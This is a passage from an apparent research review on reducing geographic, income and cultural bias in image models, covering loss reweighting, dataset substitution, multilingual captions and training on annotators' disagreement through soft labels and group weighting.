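In *Classification for everyone*, Jindal, Singh and Gadgil (2023) fine-tuned two ImageNet models on about 30,000 photographs from the Dollar Street website. After training on photographs from homes with more than $600 a month, one of the models, VGG16, had the right label in its first five guesses for 84.4% of photographs from other such homes, but only 62.3% from poorer homes. Training it on poorer homes instead raised the figure for poorer homes to 72.2%. Both versions used the same list of labels, so the difference came from the pictures.

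They also tried keeping the same photographs and changing how much each one counted. During training, a model's error on a picture, called the loss, determines how far the procedure adjusts the model. Jindal and colleagues divided each picture's loss by the income of the household:

batch loss = mean income in the batch × sum of (loss for each picture / income of its household)

If a batch has two photographs of stoves, one from a home on $100 a month and one from a home on $1,900, the mean income is $1,000. Dividing the mean by each home's income gives the first picture's loss a weight of 10 and the second's a weight of about 0.53. The same mistake therefore adds 19 times as much to the total loss when it is made on the poorer family's stove.

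With these weights, accuracy varied less with income, but VGG16's overall accuracy on new photographs fell from 81.6% to 75.6%. The drop is unsurprising because Dollar Street incomes range so widely that one photograph could count hundreds of times as much as another. A milder method, focal loss, reduces the weight of pictures that the model already classifies easily, and it lowered overall accuracy by only about one point. Across income levels, accuracy then ranged from 82.5% to 87.5%, compared with 82.5% to 90% before. The lowest accuracy did not change, so the gap narrowed because accuracy fell at the income levels where it had been highest.

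These weights are a rare case of a written record directly changing how a model trains, because they depend on Gapminder's income figures. The quality of the record also mattered. ImageNet has no household incomes, so the researchers based the weights for its photographs on the average income of the continent where each was taken, and the gap between low and high incomes grew.

### Swapping GeoDE photographs into ImageNet

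*GeoDE* compared two training sets of the same size. The first contained 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the objects in the GeoDE dataset. The second replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE photographs from six regions, leaving 8,533 from ImageNet. In both cases the researchers trained only the model's final step, which chooses the label, and did not change the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers.

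On GeoDE's own test photographs, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa, the worst-served region, and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, so the gap shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But the test photographs and the new training photographs came from the same project, which used paid contributors. The researchers recognised that the model might only have adapted to that style of picture, so they also tested it on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street.

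| Object in Dollar Street | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Light fixture | 36% | 63% |
| Cleaning equipment | 19% | 36% |
| Hand soap | 49% | 65% |
| Cooking pot | 49% | 61% |
| Medicine | 80% | 78% |
| Stove | 89% | 85% |
| Dustbin | 76% | 68% |
| Average of all 13 | 60% | 69% |

The average rose by nine points, a more believable estimate of the benefit than the 24-point gain for Africa. GeoDE's definition of a stove excluded wood and charcoal stoves, so the new photographs may have taught the model a narrower idea of a stove than Dollar Street's families have, though the researchers did not test this. They also did not break these results down by income, so most of the gains could have been for richer homes.

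A model learns most from pictures like the ones it is tested on. When tested on Dollar Street, a model needed 3,000 GeoDE training photographs to match the accuracy of one trained on 250 Dollar Street photographs. When tested on GeoDE, a model trained on 4,788 Dollar Street photographs was still less accurate than one trained on 250 GeoDE photographs.

Adding one region's photographs at a time raised accuracy most for that region, but also raised it for Europe. Accuracy was still rising when the photographs ran out, so more would probably help. However, at $1.08 each, the 29,820 already used cost about $32,000.

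### Rebalancing a small training set

Many people who build a recognition system have only a few hundred pictures of their own and start from a model that somebody else trained. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested this with 128 pictures of 15 household objects. At first, 10% of the pictures came from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, which draws largely on richer regions. After fine-tuning on this mix, a model first trained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street test photographs, and one first trained on GeoDE recognised 13.1%.

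They then raised Dollar Street's share to 20%, keeping the total at 128, and the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. About 13 more photographs from Dollar Street helped more than starting from a geographically diverse model. All three scores are very low for a test that allows five guesses. With only 15 objects to choose from, random guessing would succeed a third of the time, so the model probably chose from a longer list. The scores also cover all Dollar Street homes together, so they do not show how much the poorest homes gained.

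Another of their experiments is closer to diversity within a label. They used CelebA, a set of portraits with labels for features such as hair colour, and combined two features under one label, for example blond and brown hair under "light hair". They first trained a model on only one of the two features, then fine-tuned it on a set of pictures in which 10% showed the other. Raising that share to 30% compensated for the gap in the earlier training in six of 12 pairs when they fine-tuned on 128 pictures, and in eight of 12 when they used 1,024.

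To do the same for stoves, a dataset builder would first have to know which photographs labelled "stove" show charcoal burners. This is probably the best practical argument for recording the specific kind of object in each photograph as well as its general label, since builders can then find the rare kinds and collect more photographs of them.

Wang and Russakovsky also compared collecting new pictures with reweighting the ones they had. One model had to detect bags under people's eyes, and 80% of the training examples with bags were men. It wrongly detected bags on men more often than on women, by about 45 percentage points. Giving women's pictures more weight, so that they counted as 40% of the examples, reduced the difference to 17 points. Adding new pictures instead reduced it from 46 points to 5. Both methods made the model slightly worse overall at telling people with bags from people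 without.

Reweighting achieved about two thirds of the improvement with no new pictures, using only a gender label already in the dataset. This is better evidence for the value of annotation than any of the results on household objects, but it comes from celebrities' faces. Reweighting might work less well on a set of stove photographs with only a handful of charcoal burners, since it adds no examples of the kinds of burner missing from the set.

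### Keeping captions in other languages

Developers of vision-language models commonly discard image-caption pairs if the caption is not in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filtering by training three versions of SigLIP, a Google model that works much like CLIP. The first learned from English pairs only, the second from pairs in every language, and the third from the same images as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each version on 10 billion pairs, and repeated the training three times from different random starting points.

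| Test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The improvement on Dollar Street looks small overall, but it was larger for the poorest homes. The English-only version recognised 29.9% of photographs from homes living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated captions, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe. On a test with categories and pictures chosen by native speakers, the version with translated captions did better for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese but about the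 same for Tamil and Swahili.

Keeping only image-caption pairs in English removes many pictures of particular places. In Re-LAION, Basu and colleagues found that South American countries made up 26.4% of the countries they could identify from Spanish captions, but only 1.8% of those from English captions. An English-only version would therefore lose many of the collection's pictures of South American kitchens.

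The lower scores on ImageNet and COCO matter because developers often judge models by those two tests, and the English-only version does best on them. Pouget and colleagues also trained a model on the translated pairs and switched to English pairs for the last sixth of the run. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.3%, almost the same as the English-only version's. It recognised 45.9% of landmarks, keeping about two of the 5.6 points that the translated version had gained. Training on English pairs first and then global pairs gave a worse trade-off.

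### SigLIP 2

Google then built a model, SigLIP 2, partly on this advice. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained it on 90% English and 10% non-English image-text pairs from a collection covering 109 languages. They tested it on Dollar Street against the original SigLIP at the same sizes. In the table, the income gap is the largest difference in accuracy between income groups.

| Size of the image network | Accuracy, SigLIP | Accuracy, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
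|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 50.3% | 54.2% | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million parameters | 52.1% | 55.2% | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million parameters | 56.3% | 56.6% | 29.2 | 28.1 |

In all eight pairs of matching models, the gap shrank by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Recognition improved only about as much for poor homes as for rich ones. Tschannen and colleagues describe the benefits by income and region as very minor or absent. A version of the original SigLIP trained on more multilingual data had a gap of 31.6 points, compared with 28.4 for SigLIP 2 at the same size, so more multilingual data does not reliably narrow the gap.

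The result is disappointing compared with the five points in Pouget and colleagues' experiment. The cause may be the smaller share of non-English pairs, or that their captions stayed in their original languages while the tests were in English. It is hard to be sure because SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures, and any of these changes could have affected the scores.

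Tschannen and colleagues had much more success with gender. They filtered the training data to reduce imbalances between men and women, and in the 303-million-parameter model a measure of the tendency to associate random objects with one gender fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. Web pictures are not labelled with household income, so filtering them by income in the same way would require estimating it first.

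### Fine-tuning image generators

Researchers have also retrained image generators on pictures from particular cultures. *SCoFT* (2024) fine-tuned a generator on 150 to 200 pictures from each of five cultures, all captioned by hand. Fifty-one participants from these cultures made 766 comparisons between pairs of generated pictures, and found the fine-tuned generator's pictures less offensive and more relevant to the culture. A generator trained on so few pictures can start to copy them instead of learning from them, so much of the project went into a training method that avoids this. Captions written by someone from the culture could name things that web captions leave out, but the comparison with the original generator doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the captions and how much from the pictures.

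Training on larger collections has also worked for single cultures. In its review of earlier work, *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) cites Japanese Stable Diffusion as an example, but notes that this approach is hard to apply to underrepresented cultures because so little material exists.

Improving a generator for one country can also make it worse for others. Malakouti (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, subtracted a generator's original internal numbers from its numbers after fine-tuning on one country. The result, a "cultural vector", is a list of the changes that the fine-tuning made:

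cultural vector = fine-tuned parameters − original parameters

One can add the vector back to the original generator at full or partial strength, which controls a trade-off between pictures that fit the culture and pictures that exaggerate it or invent things. When Malakouti simply combined the vectors for several countries, they interfered with one another, and the generator got worse at countries outside the training data. To fix this, Malakouti uses written descriptions to estimate how similar cultures are, then merges the vectors accordingly.

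### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

If the mix of pictures shapes a model, labels on those pictures should help predict the model's biases. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is earlier and smaller than Re-LAION, and developers have trained versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion on it. The researchers used software to find nearly 200 million people in its pictures and label each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity.

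To make the labels, they had three vision-language models label a sample of the people, kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, and trained a classifier on those to label the rest. Two annotators then checked 648 images. On race and ethnicity, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. Their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. The classifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very high.

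The main result is that a linear formula predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often men and women appear in pictures whose text contains particular words. If "engineer" mostly accompanies pictures of men, for instance, one would expect the model to associate engineers with men. The researchers measured both the imbalance in the training data and the bias in the models, then compared them, which is stronger evidence than the usual observation that biased models have unbalanced training data. The result is still a correlation, and 30% to 40% of the bias needs another explanation.

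The finding may also not carry over to household objects, because it concerns gender. Captions often contain the word that a model learns to associate with men or women, but they seldom mention a family's income or the fuel in its stove. Adding the labels did not make CLIP less biased. They would reduce bias only if someone used them to rebalance the pictures and retrained the model, as Tschannen and colleagues did with gender in different data.

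### The same pictures with two sets of labels

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, the GeoDE team and Pouget and colleagues all gave their models pictures that earlier models had lacked, so finding out what annotation contributes would require training two models on the same pictures with different labels. For example, one model could learn from the thousand stove photographs with only the aggregated label "stove", and the other from the same photographs with fuller labels that also include "gas hob" or "charcoal burner". Both models would need the same starting point and number of training steps, and the training would have to be repeated several times so that chance differences between runs were not mistaken for an effect of the labels.

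A better version would vary the pictures as well. The table gives invented accuracies on photographs from poor homes for four models.

| Training pictures | Aggregated labels | Fuller labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly from rich homes | 40% | 43% |
| Same number, more from poor homes | 55% | 62% |

In this example, new pictures alone add 15 points and fuller labels alone add 3. Together they add 22, which is 4 more than the sum, because a label for charcoal burners helps little until the dataset contains pictures of them. Someone who compared only the 40% with the 62% would attribute all 22 points to "diverse data". Fine-tuning experiments on Dollar Street make roughly this kind of comparison.

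*Culture Affordance Atlas* already provides the fuller labels for such an experiment, because it names the object in each Dollar Street photograph, but scoring would be harder. If the test accepts only "stove", a model trained to output "charcoal burner" is marked wrong for a correct answer. If it accepts only the fuller name, a model trained to output "stove" is marked wrong. The fairest method would be to score both models against both sets of labels and report all the results.

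Dollar Street is also rather small for the purpose. If a researcher tests on a fifth of the 21,536 photographs that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues used, only about 1,080 will be from the poorest quarter. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points either way, as large as the hypothetical effect of the labels. The real uncertainty is larger because those 1,080 photographs would come from only about 20 homes, and photographs from one home resemble each other. Repeating the experiment until every home had been in the test group once would help.

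The closest result above to this experiment is the comparison between Pouget and colleagues' second and third versions of SigLIP, which were trained on the same pictures with different captions. On Dollar Street, adding pictures with captions in other languages raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over the English-only version, and translating those captions added another 1.1 points. On landmarks, the two steps added 2.3 and 3.3 points. Changing the captions alone can therefore affect how well a model recognises things, and for household objects it seems to have mattered more than adding pictures.

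The pictures still taught the model a good deal. The researchers also tested the image half of each model separately, using up to 25 examples per region to teach it to identify where a GeoDE photograph was taken. The English-only version was right 38.9% of the time, the multilingual version 49.6% and the translated version 50.4%, so nearly all the gain came from the pictures rather than the translation. The new pictures probably taught both global versions what the world looks like, while the translated captions taught one of them the English names that the Dollar Street test uses.

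Translation is also quite different from the annotation that Nwatu and colleagues recommended. The software worked only from the original captions, so it added no information about the pictures, and it may have replaced some precise local words with general English ones. If a Kenyan caption named a particular kind of charcoal burner, the software may well have translated this as "stove".

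## Training models on annotators' disagreement

Dataset builders such as ImageNet's often collect several votes on each picture but release only one label. Researchers have used several methods to train models on the individual votes instead. In image studies, the main benefit is that models become less confident about pictures that people are unsure about. Accuracy improves less, and hardly any studies have tested whether the models work better for underrepresented groups.

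### Ten annotators and one bowl

Suppose ten people label a picture of a wide, round vessel. Eight from one region call it a "bowl", and two from another region call it a "basin", the usual word there.

A classifier gives each category a probability, and the usual training loss is

L = −Σ q_k log p_k

where the sum runs over the categories k, p_k is the model's probability for category k, and q_k is the share of annotators who chose it. Majority vote replaces these shares with 1 for "bowl" and 0 for "basin", so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of "bowl". A soft label keeps the shares at 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match them.

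Group weighting changes the shares before training. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the formula from survey statistics:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

If the two regions have equal populations, each answer from the first has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each answer from the second has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. "Bowl" and "basin" then each total 5, so the weighted label is 50% "bowl" and 50% "basin". The table gives the loss for three possible models.

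| Model's probabilities | Majority vote | Soft label | Weighted by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% bowl, 1% basin | 0.01 | 0.93 | 2.31 |
| 80% bowl, 20% basin | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% bowl, 50% basin | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Majority vote favours near-certainty, the soft label favours 80/20, and the weighted label favours an even split.

The soft label reflects any imbalance in the pool of annotators. Even if everyone's vocabulary stayed the same, the label would be 90/10 with nine annotators from the first region and one from the second, and 50/50 with five from each.

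Weighting corrects the imbalance but makes the result depend heavily on a few people's answers. If one of the two annotators from the second region had clicked "bowl" by mistake, the weighted share for "basin" would drop from 50% to 25%. Weighting can also shrink a minority's share. If the second region had only 5% of the population, "basin" would get 5%, less than the 20% it had without weighting.

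The model's only input is the picture, so none of these labels trains it to output "basin" for people from the second region and "bowl" for everyone else. After training on the majority vote or the soft label, it outputs "bowl" for everyone. Soft labels also don't help with Dollar Street's picture of grass, because annotators agree on it.

### Predicting each person's answer

To give different people different answers, a model needs information about them. It can learn the probability of an answer given the picture and either the annotator or the annotator's group. For the vessel, it could then learn "bowl" for one region and "basin" for the other, and the larger group would no longer outvote the smaller one.

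Researchers have mostly developed models of annotators' disagreement for text, such as comments that some readers find offensive. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes three designs from earlier work. The first is a separate model for each annotator. The second is a single model that predicts all the annotators' answers in one output. The third is a shared network with a separate final layer for each annotator. The shared network learns the task from everyone's answers, and each final layer learns one person's habits from that person's answers.

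*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts an annotator's rating from numerical representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. Users can choose the make-up of a jury and see its predicted vote. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the jury changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

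Modelling disagreement by group can require more answers than a dataset has. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that predicts an answer from the comment, the annotator's group and the group that the comment is about. With ten groups of each kind, there are 100 pairings, and few datasets have many answers for all of them, so the paper proposes a more compact design. Even with two regions, if only two people from one of them gave answers, a model can't distinguish a regional word from those two people's habits.

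Information about annotators' groups can also be used to remove disagreement. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates the errors that members of a group tend to share, then corrects for them to recover a single true label. Its method recovered labels more accurately and trained better classifiers than methods that ignored groups, on two synthetic and four real datasets. Applied to the vessel, it might well treat "basin" as a regional mistake, which would be sensible only if the object had one correct name.

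### CIFAR-10H

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known image dataset with soft labels. It uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

The researchers trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and on single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder test in which a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. They improved the loss measured against the correct labels much more, reducing it by 29% on the first test and 38% on the second. The models trained on soft labels were less confident when they were wrong, which is useful if a person checks the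 cases the model is unsure about.

Some of the gain may not depend on people's answers. Label smoothing takes a little probability from each label and spreads it over the other categories, which requires no extra annotation. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises research on soft labels, including the CIFAR-10H study, for not systematically testing smoothing as an alternative. Peterson and colleagues did test other artificial soft labels, including mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. The human labels usually brought models closer to annotators' answers than the artificial ones did, but for one network, mixup gave a lower loss on a set of newer photographs (0.45 against 0.49).

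The disagreement in CIFAR-10H also has little to do with culture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers chose them partly because people seldom disagree about clear photographs. Even so, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that more than 80% of them had an uncertainty score below 0.1. People who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a cat or a dog disagree for a different reason than people who see the same vessel clearly and call it different things.

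### Separating soft labels from better labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, selected to cover a wide range of annotator disagreement. They trained a small classifier on top of the image model DINOv2, which they left unchanged, and repeated the training ten times. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels, a difference well within chance variation.

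In the experiment, training on soft labels lowered the average KL divergence from 0.596 to 0.406. KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the annotators' proportions, and equals the soft-label loss minus the lowest value that loss can take. For the vessel, the lowest possible loss is 0.50, so a model that is 99% sure of "bowl" has a divergence of 0.93 − 0.50, or 0.43. The lower average is unsurprising, because training on soft labels reduces exactly this quantity.

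Adding annotators can correct wrong labels as well as record disagreement, and a study that compares new soft labels with old single labels mixes the two effects. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated them using handwritten digits and synthetic pictures that blend two digits. They asked 480 people, about six per picture, to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones.

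They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the network LeNet, measured against the new majority.

| Test pictures | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
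| Synthetic, annotators agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Where the original labels were poor, correcting them helped more than softening them. Soft labels still gave some improvement in every row, and on disputed pictures they brought the network's probabilities much closer to the proportions of annotators who chose each label.

The scores also depended on which labels counted as correct. On disputed synthetic digits, the network trained on the original labels scored 88.0% against those labels but only 56.3% against the annotators' majority. The network trained on soft labels scored 59.4% against the original labels and 65.1% against the majority.

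Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same gains for natural photographs. Reading blurred or blended digits mostly tests eyesight, although handwriting also differs between countries (many Europeans cross their sevens).

### Whether underrepresented groups gain

CIFAR-10H and the two later studies measured accuracy and how well models' confidence matched people's answers. None compared results across groups of people. For the vessel, that would mean checking how often the model answers "basin" for people who use that word. A model that matches the 80/20 split perfectly will still never answer "basin" if it reports only its most probable answer.

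Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, analysed harm scores for 1,000 generated pictures from the same 637 annotators whose comments Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied. The annotators belonged to 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity. In simulations, the researchers compared five answers from one group with five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black annotators flagged 24 to 28 that the others usually passed, and a pooled label would lose those judgements.

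The researchers then told a small version of Google's Gemma model which group to answer for. The rank correlation between its scores and the group's rose from an average of 0.024 to 0.23, which is still weak. It rose by about 0.21 for both Black and White annotators, so describing the group did not particularly help with the group that the model had matched worse. This also tested prompts, since nobody trained Gemma on the answers.

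Training a model for a particular group can help only if groups differ in what the model predicts. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, studied models that predict where people look in a picture, using eye-tracking data from 27,384 viewers. Predictions built from one group's gaze were only marginally better for that group than those built from a mixed pool of the same size, because the groups looked at much the same places. The groups differed more in how long they looked. Black viewers, for example, spent 12% longer per glance than White viewers. Gustafson and colleagues found that annotators from a household's region and from elsewhere rejected Dollar Street labels at almost the same rate, so a model trained to predict each region's votes on those photographs would probably learn little.

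The closest evidence on group weighting is a simulation with text. Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets and invented two equally common types of people, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. They trained models on pools with too few of the more sensitive type, then counted that type's answers twice to restore the balance. The models' probabilities came closer to the population's proportions, but their accuracy hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, weighting did not help across the whole set, though it did on the most disputed tweets. Because the researchers invented both types, the result shows that the arithmetic works but not how large the benefit would be for a real group.

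### Whose answers a majority vote drops

The best direct evidence on what is lost by aggregating annotators' labels also comes from text. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's answers with the majority's in three datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. For sentiment, agreement was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators.

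Some of those people may have been careless, so the researchers compared groups in the sentiment data. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03). They found no significant difference by gender or politics. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26. The statistical test appears to include more scores than the dataset has annotators, which makes the p-value hard to interpret. The study shows clearly that majority labels fit some people much worse than others, but only suggests that race is a reason.

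Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail that dataset builders can publish: the aggregated label, the proportions behind it, each person's answers without names, or those answers with details of each person's background. The proportions are enough to make a soft label, but "80% bowl, 20% basin" doesn't show whether the people who answered "basin" share a region or misread the picture. The researchers therefore urge builders to release each annotator's labels, and backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and let users decide how to combine the labels.

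### Disagreement as information

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, use *perspectivist* for research that treats differences between annotators as information rather than noise around one true answer. They argue that two meanings of "bias" have misled dataset builders. An annotator whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but may know more about the subject than the others. In one of their examples, image annotators in Venezuela seemed to make errors because Spanish words covered slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. "Basin" could be an error of this kind.

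Munir and colleagues go further, describing majority voting as a source of discrimination after reviewing 346 papers. They argue that standard agreement scores give dataset builders an incentive to remove dissenting annotators. For subjective matters such as safety or identity, they consider the correct label to be a distribution of answers. They recommend systems that preserve disagreement, and discussions in which annotators explain their answers. Their argument is persuasive for hate speech, which features heavily in the review. It is less clearly relevant to recognising objects. The seven conferences they searched do not include the main computer-vision ones, and an object can have one correct label even when annotators disagree, as when half of them mistake a blurred cat for a dog.

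The most practical objection is that some disagreement is error. If one annotator in ten accidentally clicks "no" on a gas hob, a soft label records the hob as 10% "not a stove", just as it would if that person had meant it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including pictures with an obvious answer, and checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. They also want builders to state which disagreements they will accept. For a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are reasonable labels, but "cat" is not.

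Privacy is a stronger objection to group-aware models than to soft labels. Training a model to predict answers by group requires linking each annotator's answers to personal details, which can identify people in small groups. Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting more labels from minorities burdens them unfairly unless they get a better service in return. Few image studies have checked whether minorities get that better service.

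Model builders must also decide whose answers count, by choosing a target population for weighting or a jury for jury learning. Fleisig and colleagues describe options ranging from counting everyone equally to relying on people with relevant expertise, which can include lived experience. They want builders to choose openly instead of using majority vote by default. They also note that demographic categories often predict answers poorly. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in a small study, *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, that people's ratings of images depended on whether they were choosing a picture for a T-shirt or a phone background, a difference that data on their age or country would not reveal.

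Builders can often avoid choosing between names for an object by accepting both "bowl" and "basin" as correct, as Volkov and colleagues did for ImageNet pictures with several valid labels. That doesn't work when a system must either show a picture or block it. If one group finds the picture harmful and another doesn't, the system's designers have to decide which group to follow.
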